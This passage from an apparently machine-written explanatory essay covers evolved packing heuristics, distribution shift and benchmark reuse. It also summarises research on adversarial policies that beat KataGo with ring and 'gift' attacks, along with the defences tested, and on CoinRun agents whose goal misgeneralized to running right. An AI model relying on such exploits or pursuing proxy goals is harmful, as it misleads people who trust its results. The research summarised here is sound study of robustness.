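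The handwritten heuristics were Best Fit, First Fit, Next Fit (which keeps only one bin open), Worst Fit (which uses the emptiest bin) and Almost Worst Fit (which tries the second emptiest first). Three of the evolved heuristics came from FunSearch. The other two, EoH and EoC, came from Evolution of Heuristics, a 2024 method that evolves a description of each heuristic in words along with its code. The method produced EoH this way and EoC by evolving only code.

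Sim and colleagues compared the number of bins used with the total size of the items divided by the capacity:

| Heuristic | Sizes in training | Overall rank | Results by data set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Fit | none | 1 | first or joint first on ten |
| FS1 | uniform | 2 | joint first on one |
| EoC | Weibull | 4 | first on one, joint first on another |
| FS2 | uniform | 8 | first on one |
| EoH | Weibull | not in the top four | never first, never last |
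| FSW | Weibull | 10 | last on all twelve |

(The paper's conclusion gives eighth place to EoH instead of FS2, but its results section and a later comparison both give it to FS2.)

FSW's average excess was 113%, so its bins were typically less than half full. Best Fit's average excess was 5.9%. FSW had or shared the best result on only one of the 6,064 lists. It came last even on a data set whose sizes followed a Weibull distribution, as in its training but with different parameters. FSW had come within 0.03% of the optimum on a list of 100,000 items, so a strategy can be almost optimal for one distribution and still be the worst in its pool on a closely related one.

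FS1, which came second, probably did well on half of the data sets because the evolved part of the heuristic had so little effect on them. The bins in these data sets have a capacity of at least 2,500, so an item will rarely leave a gap of 21 or less. Nearly every bin with room for the item then gets the same score of 0.99, and FS1 uses the first one, which makes it behave almost exactly like First Fit. Its second place may therefore not be evidence that an evolved heuristic can work well in general.

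The overall ranking also depends on which data sets Sim and colleagues included. They added up the average result for each data set, so a set of 10 lists counted as much as one with 3,840. FS2's only win came on a set with capacities from 100 to 150, close to the capacity of 150 used in its training. It would have ranked higher on a benchmark with more sets like that.

A second experiment shows how specific this advantage is. Sim and colleagues evolved 100 lists for each heuristic on which it beat all the others, although they found none for Next Fit. All the sizes came from the uniform distribution between 20 and 100 that FS1 and FS2 had trained on, and the search changed the order of the items. They then checked how often each heuristic came within 1% of the best result on lists that it had not won:

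| Heuristic | Evolved lists, sizes 20 to 100 | The 12 data sets |
|---|---|---|
| FS2 | 28% | 27% |
| FS1 | 20% | 30% |
| Best Fit | 12% | 40% |

FS2 did better than any other heuristic on orders chosen to favour its rivals, as long as the sizes were familiar. Once the sizes changed, Best Fit was more reliable.

Sim and colleagues also tried to improve the evolved heuristics by tuning the numbers in their code. This changed the average excess across the benchmark by at most 2.5%, and they suggest that no amount of tuning would help such specialised heuristics. But they tuned the heuristics on lists from the original training distributions, so the experiment could not show whether tuning for a new distribution would work. Herrmann and Pallez's results suggest that it can. When they tuned the two-threshold rule separately for several other uniform and Weibull distributions, a version of it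 beat all the evolved and handwritten heuristics they tried. They don't claim this would work for short lists or lists with many small items.

### When is a specialist worth having?

An evolved heuristic can still be a good choice for someone who knows what sizes to expect. On uniform lists of 1,000 items, FS1 uses about 2.5 fewer bins than Best Fit for every 100 bins needed. On lists made up entirely of items of size 10, it uses 25 more. The break-even point, g/(g + L), is 2.5/27.5, or about 9%, so FS1 is the better choice if lists of small items account for less than that share of the bins needed. A firm that can see the range of sizes before it starts packing could do better still by using FS1 for the usual lists and Best Fit for the others.

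Sim and colleagues object that evolving a heuristic is expensive, citing $800 to $1,400 per FunSearch experiment. The FunSearch supplement gives that estimate for a problem in pure mathematics, not for packing. Even if evolving a packing heuristic costs $1,400, a firm that packs 1,000 items a day would save about ten bins a day and, at $1 per bin, recover that in 140 days. A stronger objection is that there may be a cheaper way to get the same specialization, since Herrmann and Pallez tuned their two thresholds in a few minutes on a laptop.

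### Adding bad instances to the training

If evolved heuristics fail because their training instances are too similar, the obvious remedy is to add instances on which they do badly. Liu, Figalli and colleagues (2026), in *RAISE*, do this during the evolution itself. They look for the heuristic h that maximises

min over s′ of result(h, s′),

where s′ can be any instance within a distance ε of a training instance. In practice, their program alternates between two searches. A language model evolves heuristics as before, but after every five generations a conventional search looks for a distribution of item sizes on which the current best heuristic does badly. The program adds an instance of this kind to the training set and rescores all the heuristics.

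The limit ε stops the second search from choosing absurd instances by capping the difference between the two distributions, averaged over all possible sizes. With 100 possible sizes, an ε of 0.002 would let the search change the sizes of up to 10% of the items.

Liu and colleagues trained on five Weibull lists and tested on five other families of distribution, with four capacities and three list lengths. These are the excess bins for a capacity of 200 and lists of 5,000 items:

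| Method | Uniform | Normal | Lognormal | Exponential | Triangular | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best Fit | 1.72% | 2.80% | 1.91% | 0.30% | 3.01% | 1.95% |
| EoH | 5.18% | 6.31% | 1.32% | 5.30% | 5.77% | 4.78% |
| EoH-S | 2.32% | 3.01% | 1.33% | 0.44% | 2.04% | 1.83% |
| RAISE | 1.95% | 2.91% | 1.25% | 0.31% | 1.92% | 1.67% |

Liu and colleagues evolved a new heuristic, EoH, with the original method and GPT-5-mini, a much newer language model than the one behind FunSearch. It still did far worse than Best Fit, so a better model does not solve the problem if the training instances stay the same. EoH-S, a successor to EoH, used 128 varied training instances instead of five. It is designed to produce a set of heuristics, but the table shows only the best one.

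RAISE had the best average in this setting and in eight of the twelve combinations of capacity and length. Best Fit led in three of the four combinations with lists of 1,000 items. Across all twelve combinations, RAISE's average excess was 1.95%, compared with 2.10% for Best Fit and 3.60% for a version of RAISE without the search for bad instances. Most of the improvement over that version therefore came from undoing the damage of specialisation, and the lead over Best Fit is small. In the table, that lead comes entirely from the lognormal and triangular lists.

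Whether the heuristic beats Best Fit also depends on ε. Liu and colleagues tried four values, and the table shows the one with the best average. Of the other three, two did worse than Best Fit and one was about equal (1.93%). Someone choosing ε without seeing the test results could easily have picked a heuristic no better than Best Fit.

All five test families lay outside the Weibull training lists, which makes this a much harder test than FunSearch's. Two of the families were not entirely new, however, because the search for bad instances builds its distributions from nine basic shapes, including uniform and Gaussian (normal) ones.

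The limit on distance may matter less than the bad instances. When Liu and colleagues removed the limit but kept the search, the average excess rose only from 1.95% to 2.01%. They compare this version to the earlier method in *Robust heuristic algorithm design with LLMs* (Karimi and others, 2025), in which a language model identifies the regions where a heuristic does badly and suggests improvements.

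The fragility of evolved heuristics varies by problem. Liu and colleagues also evolved rules for assigning jobs with unpredictable durations to machines as they arrive. They trained on five instances with uniformly distributed durations and tested on five distributions. With ten machines, the average finishing time on a normalised scale was 1.228 for EoH, 1.227 for RAISE and 1.356 for the best handwritten rule. EoH, the original method, kept a clear lead over the handwritten rules, and RAISE's training on bad instances added almost nothing. The handwritten rules were basic priority rules, such as doing the shortest job first, so the lead may partly reflect weak competition.

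### Evolving a set of specialists

Another response is to evolve many specialized heuristics at once instead of looking for one that works everywhere, as Gungordu, Xiong and Fekri (2026) do in *MOSAIC*. They divide the possible instances into a grid by measurable features, such as how the distances between cities are distributed, and keep the best heuristic found for each cell. Their program repeatedly takes two heuristics from distant parts of the grid and searches for instances on which one beats the other by a wide margin. These instances fill new cells, and the language model then writes new heuristics for them. Finally, the program picks a small set of heuristics that complement each other on a separate group of instances.

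Gungordu and colleagues tested sets of heuristics evolved by language models on the travelling salesman problem and the knapsack problem, where the aim is to choose the most valuable items within a weight limit. They ran three or five heuristics on each instance and counted only the best result. On the travelling salesman problem, they trained with 50 cities and tested with up to 200. At 200 cities, with GPT-5-nano as the language model, the best of MOSAIC's three tours was on average 12.2% longer than the reference optimum, compared with 16.0% for EoH-S and 27.8% for a handwritten greedy rule. MOSAIC therefore kept its lead on problems four times as large as those in training.

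The knapsack results, with training on 100 items, are less encouraging. They show how far the value of the chosen items fell short of the optimum:

| Items | Greedy rule alone | MOSAIC, best of three | MOSAIC, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.569% | 0.183% | 0.145% |
| 100 | 0.259% | 0.119% | 0.095% |
| 200 | 0.193% | 0.115% | 0.085% |
| 500 | 0.135% | 0.177% | 0.118% |

At 500 items, the greedy rule alone did better than the best of three evolved specialists and nearly as well as the best of five. The other evolved sets did worse. With the same language model, their best-of-three results were worse than the greedy rule's at every size from 100 items up. Adding the greedy rule to the set of three would be a simple precaution, since the best of the four results can never be worse than the greedy rule's own.

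Keeping the specialists separate seems to matter more than searching for new instances. On the travelling salesman problem, MOSAIC's average gap in one set of tests was 9.6%. It rose to 10.2% when Gungordu and colleagues kept the original instances throughout, and to 13.1% when they replaced the grid with a single population ranked by overall performance, which discarded the specialists and left many near-duplicates.

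For these two problems, a user can run several heuristics and keep the best result, because nobody has to act on a tour or a selection of items until every heuristic has finished. In online packing, each item has to stay where the heuristic puts it, so the packing firm would have to choose a specialist before it knew all the sizes and could not count on getting the best of three results.

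## Do game programs stronger than any human play optimally?

The strongest programs for Go and chess beat every human, but they do not play optimally. KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, lost more than 97% of its games to an opponent that researchers had trained to beat it, even though novices could beat that opponent. In simple chess endgames, where computers have worked out perfect play, a strong program makes almost no mistakes, but programs trained in a similar way can do badly at games whose perfect strategy can be written in a few lines.

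### How programs learn from their own games

AlphaZero, which the company DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go from the rules alone. It used self-play, in which a program improves by playing against itself:

1. A neural network looks at a position and estimates how promising each move is and who is likely to win.
2. A search uses these estimates to look ahead and choose a move.
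3. The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its move estimates come closer to the search's choices, and its forecast of the winner comes closer to the actual result.
5. The improved network plays the next games.

Researchers measure the amount of search in visits per move, which is roughly the number of positions the program examines before it moves.

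*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports a 100-game match between AlphaZero and Stockfish, a leading chess program. AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72. Since it lost none, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its loss rate at 3%, but only against that version of Stockfish under the same conditions.

### Exploitability

In a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, the value of the game is the best result a player can guarantee against any opponent. A strategy's exploitability is how much an opponent who knows the strategy and replies as well as possible gains over that value. A strategy is unexploitable if its exploitability is zero.

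In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, the value of the game is 0. A player who always plays paper has an exploitability of 1, because an opponent can always play scissors. Choosing each move at random with equal probability reduces the exploitability to 0.

Rock-paper-scissors is non-transitive because paper beats rock and scissors beats paper, but scissors loses to rock. Suppose a program starts by always playing rock, and each new version is the best reply to the previous one. The versions play rock, paper, scissors, rock and so on. Each new version wins every game against its predecessor, yet all of them are exactly as exploitable as the first. This includes the second version, paper, which has beaten all past versions.

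A good record against humans does not limit how exploitable a strategy is either. If people play rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, "always paper" wins half its games and loses a quarter, averaging 0.25 points per game. The unexploitable strategy has the best worst case but averages 0 against these people.

Some forms of self-play avoid the cycle. If each new version is the best reply to the average of all past versions, the average approaches the equal mixture. Some researchers argued in 2020 that real games become more transitive as players get better, which also gave reason to hope that cycles would matter less in games like Go.

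Nobody can calculate a Go program's exploitability, because there are too many positions. But any opponent that beats the program gives a lower bound on it, just as an adversarial instance gives a lower bound on a packing heuristic's worst-case ratio. If two perfect players alternate colours in a game without draws, each wins half the time. So if an opponent wins 97% of such games against the program, the program's exploitability is at least 47 percentage points, out of a possible 50.

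### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

KataGo, like AlphaZero, learns by self-play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues froze one version of KataGo and trained a new program on games against it. The new program could run KataGo's network on any position, which helped it predict KataGo's replies, but it could not see the network's internal numbers. During games it could only place stones or pass.

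The first attacker built by Wang and colleagues exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It got KataGo to pass while the attacker was ahead under the computer rules KataGo had trained on. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. After they added a rule that kept KataGo from passing too early, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

The second attacker exploits a more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring-shaped group, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo misjudges how safe such rings are. It typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and this estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

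More search helped KataGo but did not remove the weakness:

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The last two win rates come from only 50 games each, so they could be off by about ten percentage points.

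The attacker beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but human novices beat the attacker, so non-transitivity persists even at the highest level of play. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

Two other programs stronger than humans shared KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. One of the researchers, a Go expert, also learned the method from the attacker's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. Other players later used the method against ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before, although many amateurs and professionals had practised with KataGo since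 2019.

### Three defences and the attacks that beat them

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023 the original attacker lost all 50 games against the newest network, even though KataGo used only 32 visits. But after further training against the improved networks, the attacker used a slightly different ring to win 47% of 400 games in which KataGo used 4,096 visits.

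In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others on later networks. For the second defence, they alternated between training KataGo and training an attacker for nine rounds, with 18% of KataGo's training games played against the latest attacker. For the third, they trained a new program with a different type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board and might therefore fail to recognise a large ring. The new program used a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

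They then trained new attackers against each defence:

| Defence | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 network | "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Same network | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 network | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | ring, last attacker of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
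| Same program | ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Same program | ring, same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives up two stones as if it could then capture one back, but the rules forbid that capture because it would repeat an earlier board position. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives a list of the moves it forbids.

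The nine rounds gave the best protection. The separately trained attacker, which had used less than 5% as much computing as the program it attacked, almost never won once that program searched 4,096 positions. But the last attacker of the nine rounds still won 42% of games when the program searched 65,536 positions.

Each defence worked well against attacks the program had already faced, which Tseng and colleagues found easy to achieve. But a defended program with an excellent record against its pool of attackers could still lose to an attacker outside the pool that used a new version of the ring. A human would find the new version no harder to handle than the old one.

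The third defence, a vision transformer, also served as a test of whether convolutional networks cause the weakness. The transformer has the same weakness, so they cannot be the whole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against itself may never have to learn to assess a ring. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, which might expose such gaps, but did not try it. The newest KataGo network they tested dates from May 2024, so the win rates may not hold for later networks.

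### How far is strong play from perfect play?

An attacker can show that a program is beatable, but not how often its ordinary moves are wrong. Measuring that requires a game, or part of a game, for which perfect play is known.

Checkers is the best-known solved game. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that it is a draw if both sides play perfectly. A program that never loses from the starting position is therefore unexploitable there, and any player who loses from it has made at least one mistake. A draw doesn't prove that both sides played perfectly, because their mistakes may have cancelled out. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, much of the strength of the champion checkers program Chinook came from a database of endgames with up to eight pieces. Once a game reached one of those positions, Chinook could look up the exact result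 instead of estimating it.

Chess players have similar databases, called tablebases, covering every position with up to seven pieces. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, used them to check Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss, so a move that only delayed a win did not count.

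With three pieces on the board, the strong version of Leela made no mistakes when it searched 400 positions per move. With four pieces, Haque and colleagues tested 20.6 million positions in which a mistake was possible. Adding up their counts gives these error rates:

| Network | Without search | 400 positions searched |
|---|---|---|
| After very little training | 10.0% | 0.83% |
| Strong (May 2021) | 0.23% | 0.003% |

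The last figure is 714 mistakes, or about one in 29,000 positions. In the queen against rook endgame, which they examined more closely, every mistake that remained after a search was in a position many moves from the win. Without search, the network also made more mistakes at distances from the win that few positions have.

Four-piece endgames are a small and easy part of chess. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) mentions that some five-piece endgames were far too difficult for Leela even with a deep search. Leela has also missed wins in ordinary games. In a game against Stockfish 12, it missed a forced checkmate in five moves even after searching more than a million positions, according to *Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022). A traditional chess program would usually find such a checkmate almost immediately.

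Husna and Müller tested KataGo on Go endgame puzzles that an exact solver can solve. The puzzles are artificial, but nobody built them to exploit KataGo. In each one, most of the board is settled and the player to move can win by half a point. On the 22 original puzzles, KataGo found a winning move 74% of the time with 100 visits. When it played out a larger and easier set against the solver, with 500 visits per move, it kept the win in 90.8% of games. In one puzzle, KataGo chose a winning move after a short search but switched to a losing one after a longer search.

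### Lost value and slower wins

Some studies do not separate moves that lose value from slower wins. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained an AlphaZero-style program to play Connect Four, another solved game, and compared its moves with a perfect solver's. The program matched the solver on 78.5% of moves. But the solver scores faster wins higher, so a move that wins one turn later than necessary counts as a mismatch. Therefore, at most 21.5% of the program's moves lost value. At least some did, because in a sample game the position swung repeatedly between a win, a draw and a loss.

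If only the result counts, a slow win is usually as good as a fast one. But in chess, a player may claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Enough slow moves in a row can turn a winning position into a draw, even if none of them would count as a mistake in Haque and colleagues' comparison.

### A simple game that self-play learns badly

In Nim, two players take turns removing one or more counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Perfect play requires only a little arithmetic. The player to move writes the heap sizes in binary and counts the 1s in each column. If every count is even, that player will lose against perfect play. Otherwise, a winning move makes every count even.

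With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the columns look like this:

| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of 1s | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The only winning move is to take seven counters from the heap of 9. That leaves 2, or 0010 in binary, and the counts become 0, 2, 2 and 4.

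Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim. Starting from heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, it found the winning first move, taking the whole heap of 9. In the position in the table, however, its network gave 97.4% of the probability to taking eight counters, which loses. Even after four million searches, the program had not found the winning move. An opponent who moves first can reach this position by taking two counters from the heap of 7, an opening that loses against optimal play but works against this program.

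Zhou and Riis distinguish between a champion, which gets the best possible result from the starting position, and an expert, which finds the best move in every position. A champion can steer the game towards positions it plays well, so its results may not reveal large weaknesses in other positions.

Their programs did worse as the number of heaps grew. With five heaps, the network correctly judged who was winning in about 90% of positions. With six heaps it was right in just over 60%, and with seven it was no better than chance. Yet the seven-heap program's rating against its own earlier versions rose for about 420 rounds of training before levelling off.

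Two further experiments suggest why. When Zhou and Riis replaced the network with a table that stored each position separately, the program chose the right move about twice as often in five-heap Nim. When they changed the rules so that each player owned certain heaps, which removed the need to count odds and evens, the network learned perfect play within ten rounds. Odd-even counts are hard to learn from examples because changing a single 1 reverses the answer, so a position that looks much like a familiar one may have the opposite result.

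The networks were small, and Zhou and Riis do not claim that the method can never master Nim. In *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, Riis (2024) proves that one restricted kind of shallow network cannot play perfectly on boards of every size when given only the current position. Giving the network the previous position as well, or having it process the heaps one at a time, can get around this limit. The proof covers what such networks could compute and does not show what they would learn from training.

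Kong and colleagues tried the first idea on a related game, Chomp. Players take turns choosing a square on a board and removing it along with everything below it and to its right, and whoever has to take the top-left square loses. On a 10-by-11 board, the standard program chose a winning move only 47% of the time. Giving it earlier positions as input did not help, but adding the solver's answers to its training did. The program then made no mistakes in 60 games against itself, but it found a winning move in only 29 of 35 randomly generated positions. This is a small sample, and on a 9-by-10 board the program did better on random positions than in its own games.

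These results show that a program can keep improving its record through self-play without learning to judge positions well. They are weaker evidence about programs stronger than any human, because anyone who knows the rule for Nim can beat the seven-heap program.

### When does an exploitable program remain good enough?

These attacks might not worry a Go player who practises with KataGo. They came from opponents built to exploit it and did not make it weaker against anyone else, so it would still beat almost every human who played normally. Its mistakes in Go endgames often involve half a point, and the strong version of Leela makes about one error in 29,000 in four-piece chess endgames.

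This answer is sufficient when nobody gains from making the program fail and an occasional mistake does little harm, as in most practice games and reviews of past games. Even then, the user should know which positions to distrust. For example, if a large ring of stones appears in a game under review, KataGo's 99% confidence that the ring's owner is winning is very weak evidence.

A high win rate is less convincing when opponents can choose how to play. Finding the ring attack took a lot of computing, but a strong human could then use it without a computer. Suppose one bot on a Go server wins 99% of its games against ordinary players and 10% against players who know the attack, while another wins 95% against both. The first bot does worse overall once more than 4/89 of opponents, or about 4.5%, know the attack, because it is 4 points ahead against ordinary players and 85 points behind against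 the others. If the games are for money, that share is likely to rise after someone publishes the method.

Wang and colleagues give automated financial trading as an example where similar failures could be far more costly. Other traders could profit from causing a program's mistakes, so a long record of gains against traders who had not looked for a weakness would not reliably predict how much the program could lose to one who had found it.

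## When does a lead on one distribution carry over to another?

A lead usually carries over when the new instances resemble the old ones, or when the leader is ahead for a reason that still holds. Image classifiers kept their ranking on new photographs even though most of their scores fell sharply. But other models that tied in testing differed widely in performance at a new hospital, and the ranking of current language models can change when only the software around them changes.

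### A bound from frequencies

Suppose a strategy fails on 1% of test instances, and no kind of instance is more than B times as common in use as in the test. Its failure rate in use is then at most B%. To see why, let p(i) be the share of instance i in the test and q(i) its share in use. The failure rate in use is the sum of q(i) over the instances on which the strategy fails. Since each q(i) is at most B × p(i),

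failure rate in use = Σ q(i) ≤ B × Σ p(i) = B × failure rate in the test,

where both sums cover only the failures. With B = 5, a failure rate of 1% can rise to 5% at most. It reaches 5% only if every instance that causes a failure becomes five times as common. By the rule of three, someone who wants a limit of 1% in use therefore needs 1,500 independent wins instead of 300.

The same reasoning can show that a lead will carry over. The packing firm's H1 is better than H2 until orders of kind C exceed 1/29 of the total, or 3.4%. If C had made up 0.5% of the test, H1 would have stayed ahead for any B up to about 6.9. But the firm's test contained no C orders, so no value of B can allow for even a few of them, and the bound does not apply. As with the rule of three, a user who knows the largest possible share of missing kinds can add it to the bound. For example, a share of 2% raises the limit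 from 5% to 7%.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) describes an older guarantee, that a model's accuracy can change by no more than the distance between the two distributions. One such measure is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of instances. Suppose a test contains ten equally common kinds of instance, and only five of them occur in use, again equally often. The distance is 50%, so under this guarantee a failure rate of 1% on the test could grow to 51% in use. B is only 2, so the frequency bound limits the failure rate to 2%. However, the distance guarantee also covers kinds missing from the test.

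Both guarantees concern a single strategy's score. Someone choosing between strategies may only need to know which will be better, and the ranking can stay the same even when the scores change a lot.

### New photographs for old benchmarks

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs that researchers use to compare object-recognition programs. By 2019 they had tuned programs against the same test photographs for almost a decade, so the leaders might have been ahead only on those photographs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of very small images in ten classes. They took images from the original sources and repeated the original labelling procedures to get 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

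Every model did worse on the new images, but the order hardly changed. These are some of the results:

| Benchmark | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
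| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 30 | 30 |

On CIFAR-10, a model's accuracy on the new test images was roughly 1.69 times its accuracy on the original ones, minus 72.7 points. A model with 95% on the original images would get about 88% on the new ones, and a model with 90% would get 79%, so a lead of 5 points would grow to 8.5. On ImageNet, the multiplier was 1.11. The newest models lost the least accuracy, which is good evidence that their progress was real, because they should have lost the most if their gains had come from tuning to the original test images.

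Recht and colleagues think the scores fell because the new images were slightly harder. They asked online workers which candidate photographs showed a given object, then built three versions of the new ImageNet test that differed in how often workers had selected the photographs. Accuracy fell by 11.8 points on the version with an average selection rate of 73%, fell by 3.2 points on the one with 85%, and rose by 2.1 points on the one with 93%. Scores therefore depend a lot on the choice of photographs, but the selection rates don't fully explain the drop. Workers selected the original photographs 71% of the time, so by this measure the new test was no harder than the old one.

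To illustrate how the order can survive, Recht and colleagues give each model a skill s and each image a difficulty. A model recognises an image with probability Φ(skill − difficulty), where Φ is again the normal distribution function. If the difficulties are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the model's accuracy is

Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)).

Suppose σ is 1 and μ rises from 0 to 0.5. The accuracy of a model with a skill of 1.8 falls from 90% to 82%, and that of a model with a skill of 1.2 falls from 80% to 69%. The more skilled model stays ahead whatever the values of μ and σ. But this result depends on the assumption that all models find the same images hard, and Recht and colleagues do not claim that it is the true explanation.

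### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Competitions on the website Kaggle provide a more direct test of whether reusing a test set makes its results unreliable. Contestants submit predictions for a set of cases, and Kaggle shows their scores on one part of the set on a public leaderboard. It keeps their scores on the other part private until the end, then uses them to decide the winners. The split is usually random, so both parts come from the same distribution. If contestants tune their models to the public part, their private scores should be lower than their public ones.

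*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. In most of the 34 competitions scored by percentage of correct answers, the average difference was within 2 percentage points, and public scores were not clearly higher. Five competitions had larger differences. One had not split its cases properly at random, and three had a public or private test set of only 90 to 209 cases. The fifth had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people, so it contained far fewer than 4,000 independent tests.

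Roelofs and colleagues conclude that contestants found it easier to make real progress than to exploit the public cases, and suggest at least 10,000 test cases as a precaution. They chose not to study changes in rank, because small random differences can reorder contestants with similar scores. A determined contestant can still fit the public cases too closely. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a physics competition with nearly 2,000 participants in which the public leader fell to eighth place on the private cases, after his team had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise the public score.

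### Accuracy on the line

Miller and colleagues examined whether the regular pattern on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 also appears when the instances change more. They trained more than 3,000 models, from neural networks to much older methods, and compared each model's accuracy on its training distribution with its accuracy on another. They plotted the results on a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%, and then fitted a straight line:

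| Training data | New data | Variation explained by the line |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | rebuilt test set (CIFAR-10.2) | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | same classes, images from ImageNet | 99.1% |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | images from 2016–2018, worst region | 98.4% |
| Wildlife photographs | cameras in new places | 53.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | same images with random noise | 44% |

The wildlife figure is for models trained only on those photographs. For models that had first trained on ImageNet, the line explained 88.1%.

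The proposed explanation comes from a simplified mathematical model in which the shift moves all the data in a random direction. With many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the one along which any given classifier separates the classes, so the shift barely affects that separation. Deviations from the line shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of dimensions. The argument requires the direction of the shift to be unrelated to the classifiers, so the pattern can disappear if an opponent who knows the classifiers chooses the direction.

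The theory also predicts a weaker pattern when the shift changes how the data vary in different directions, as ordinary random noise does. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding noise that varied in the same way as the CIFAR-10 images. The line explained 93% of the variation with this noise, compared with 44% with ordinary noise.

### When several rules fit the same tests

Miller and colleagues found no precise linear relationship between models' accuracy on images of breast cancer tissue from familiar hospitals and their accuracy on images from a new hospital. Models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently, and some models had evidently relied on details that differed at the new hospital.

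In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well in testing but behave differently in use. This can happen even when the models differ only in the random seed used in training.

Many rules can fit the same data. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 possible combinations. If the source of the training and test data produces only 1,000 of them, 2^24 (about 17 million) yes-or-no rules give the right answer on all 1,000 and differ only on the other 24. More data from that source cannot distinguish these rules, so which one a program learns depends on other things, such as which is easiest to learn.

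A better test score can predict a worse result in use. Suppose a model can recognise cows by their shape, which is right 90% of the time both in the test and in use, or by the grass behind them, which is right 95% of the time in the test but 40% in use. A model that relies on the grass for a share w of its answers scores 90 + 5w in the test and 90 − 50w in use, so it loses ten points in use for every point it gains in the test. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data and irrelevant features together can also make accuracy on new data fall as test accuracy rises. They prove for a linear classifier that errors on new data can be large under these conditions.

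In CoinRun, a simple video game, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, so the rules "get the coin" and "run to the right" earned the same reward on every level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents were still good at avoiding obstacles, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

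Counting collected coins understates the problem, because an agent can run into a coin on its way. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the usual way collected 59.1% of the moved coins, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. Langosco and colleagues found that their agents did somewhat better than one that ignored the coin, so the coin may have influenced them somewhat.

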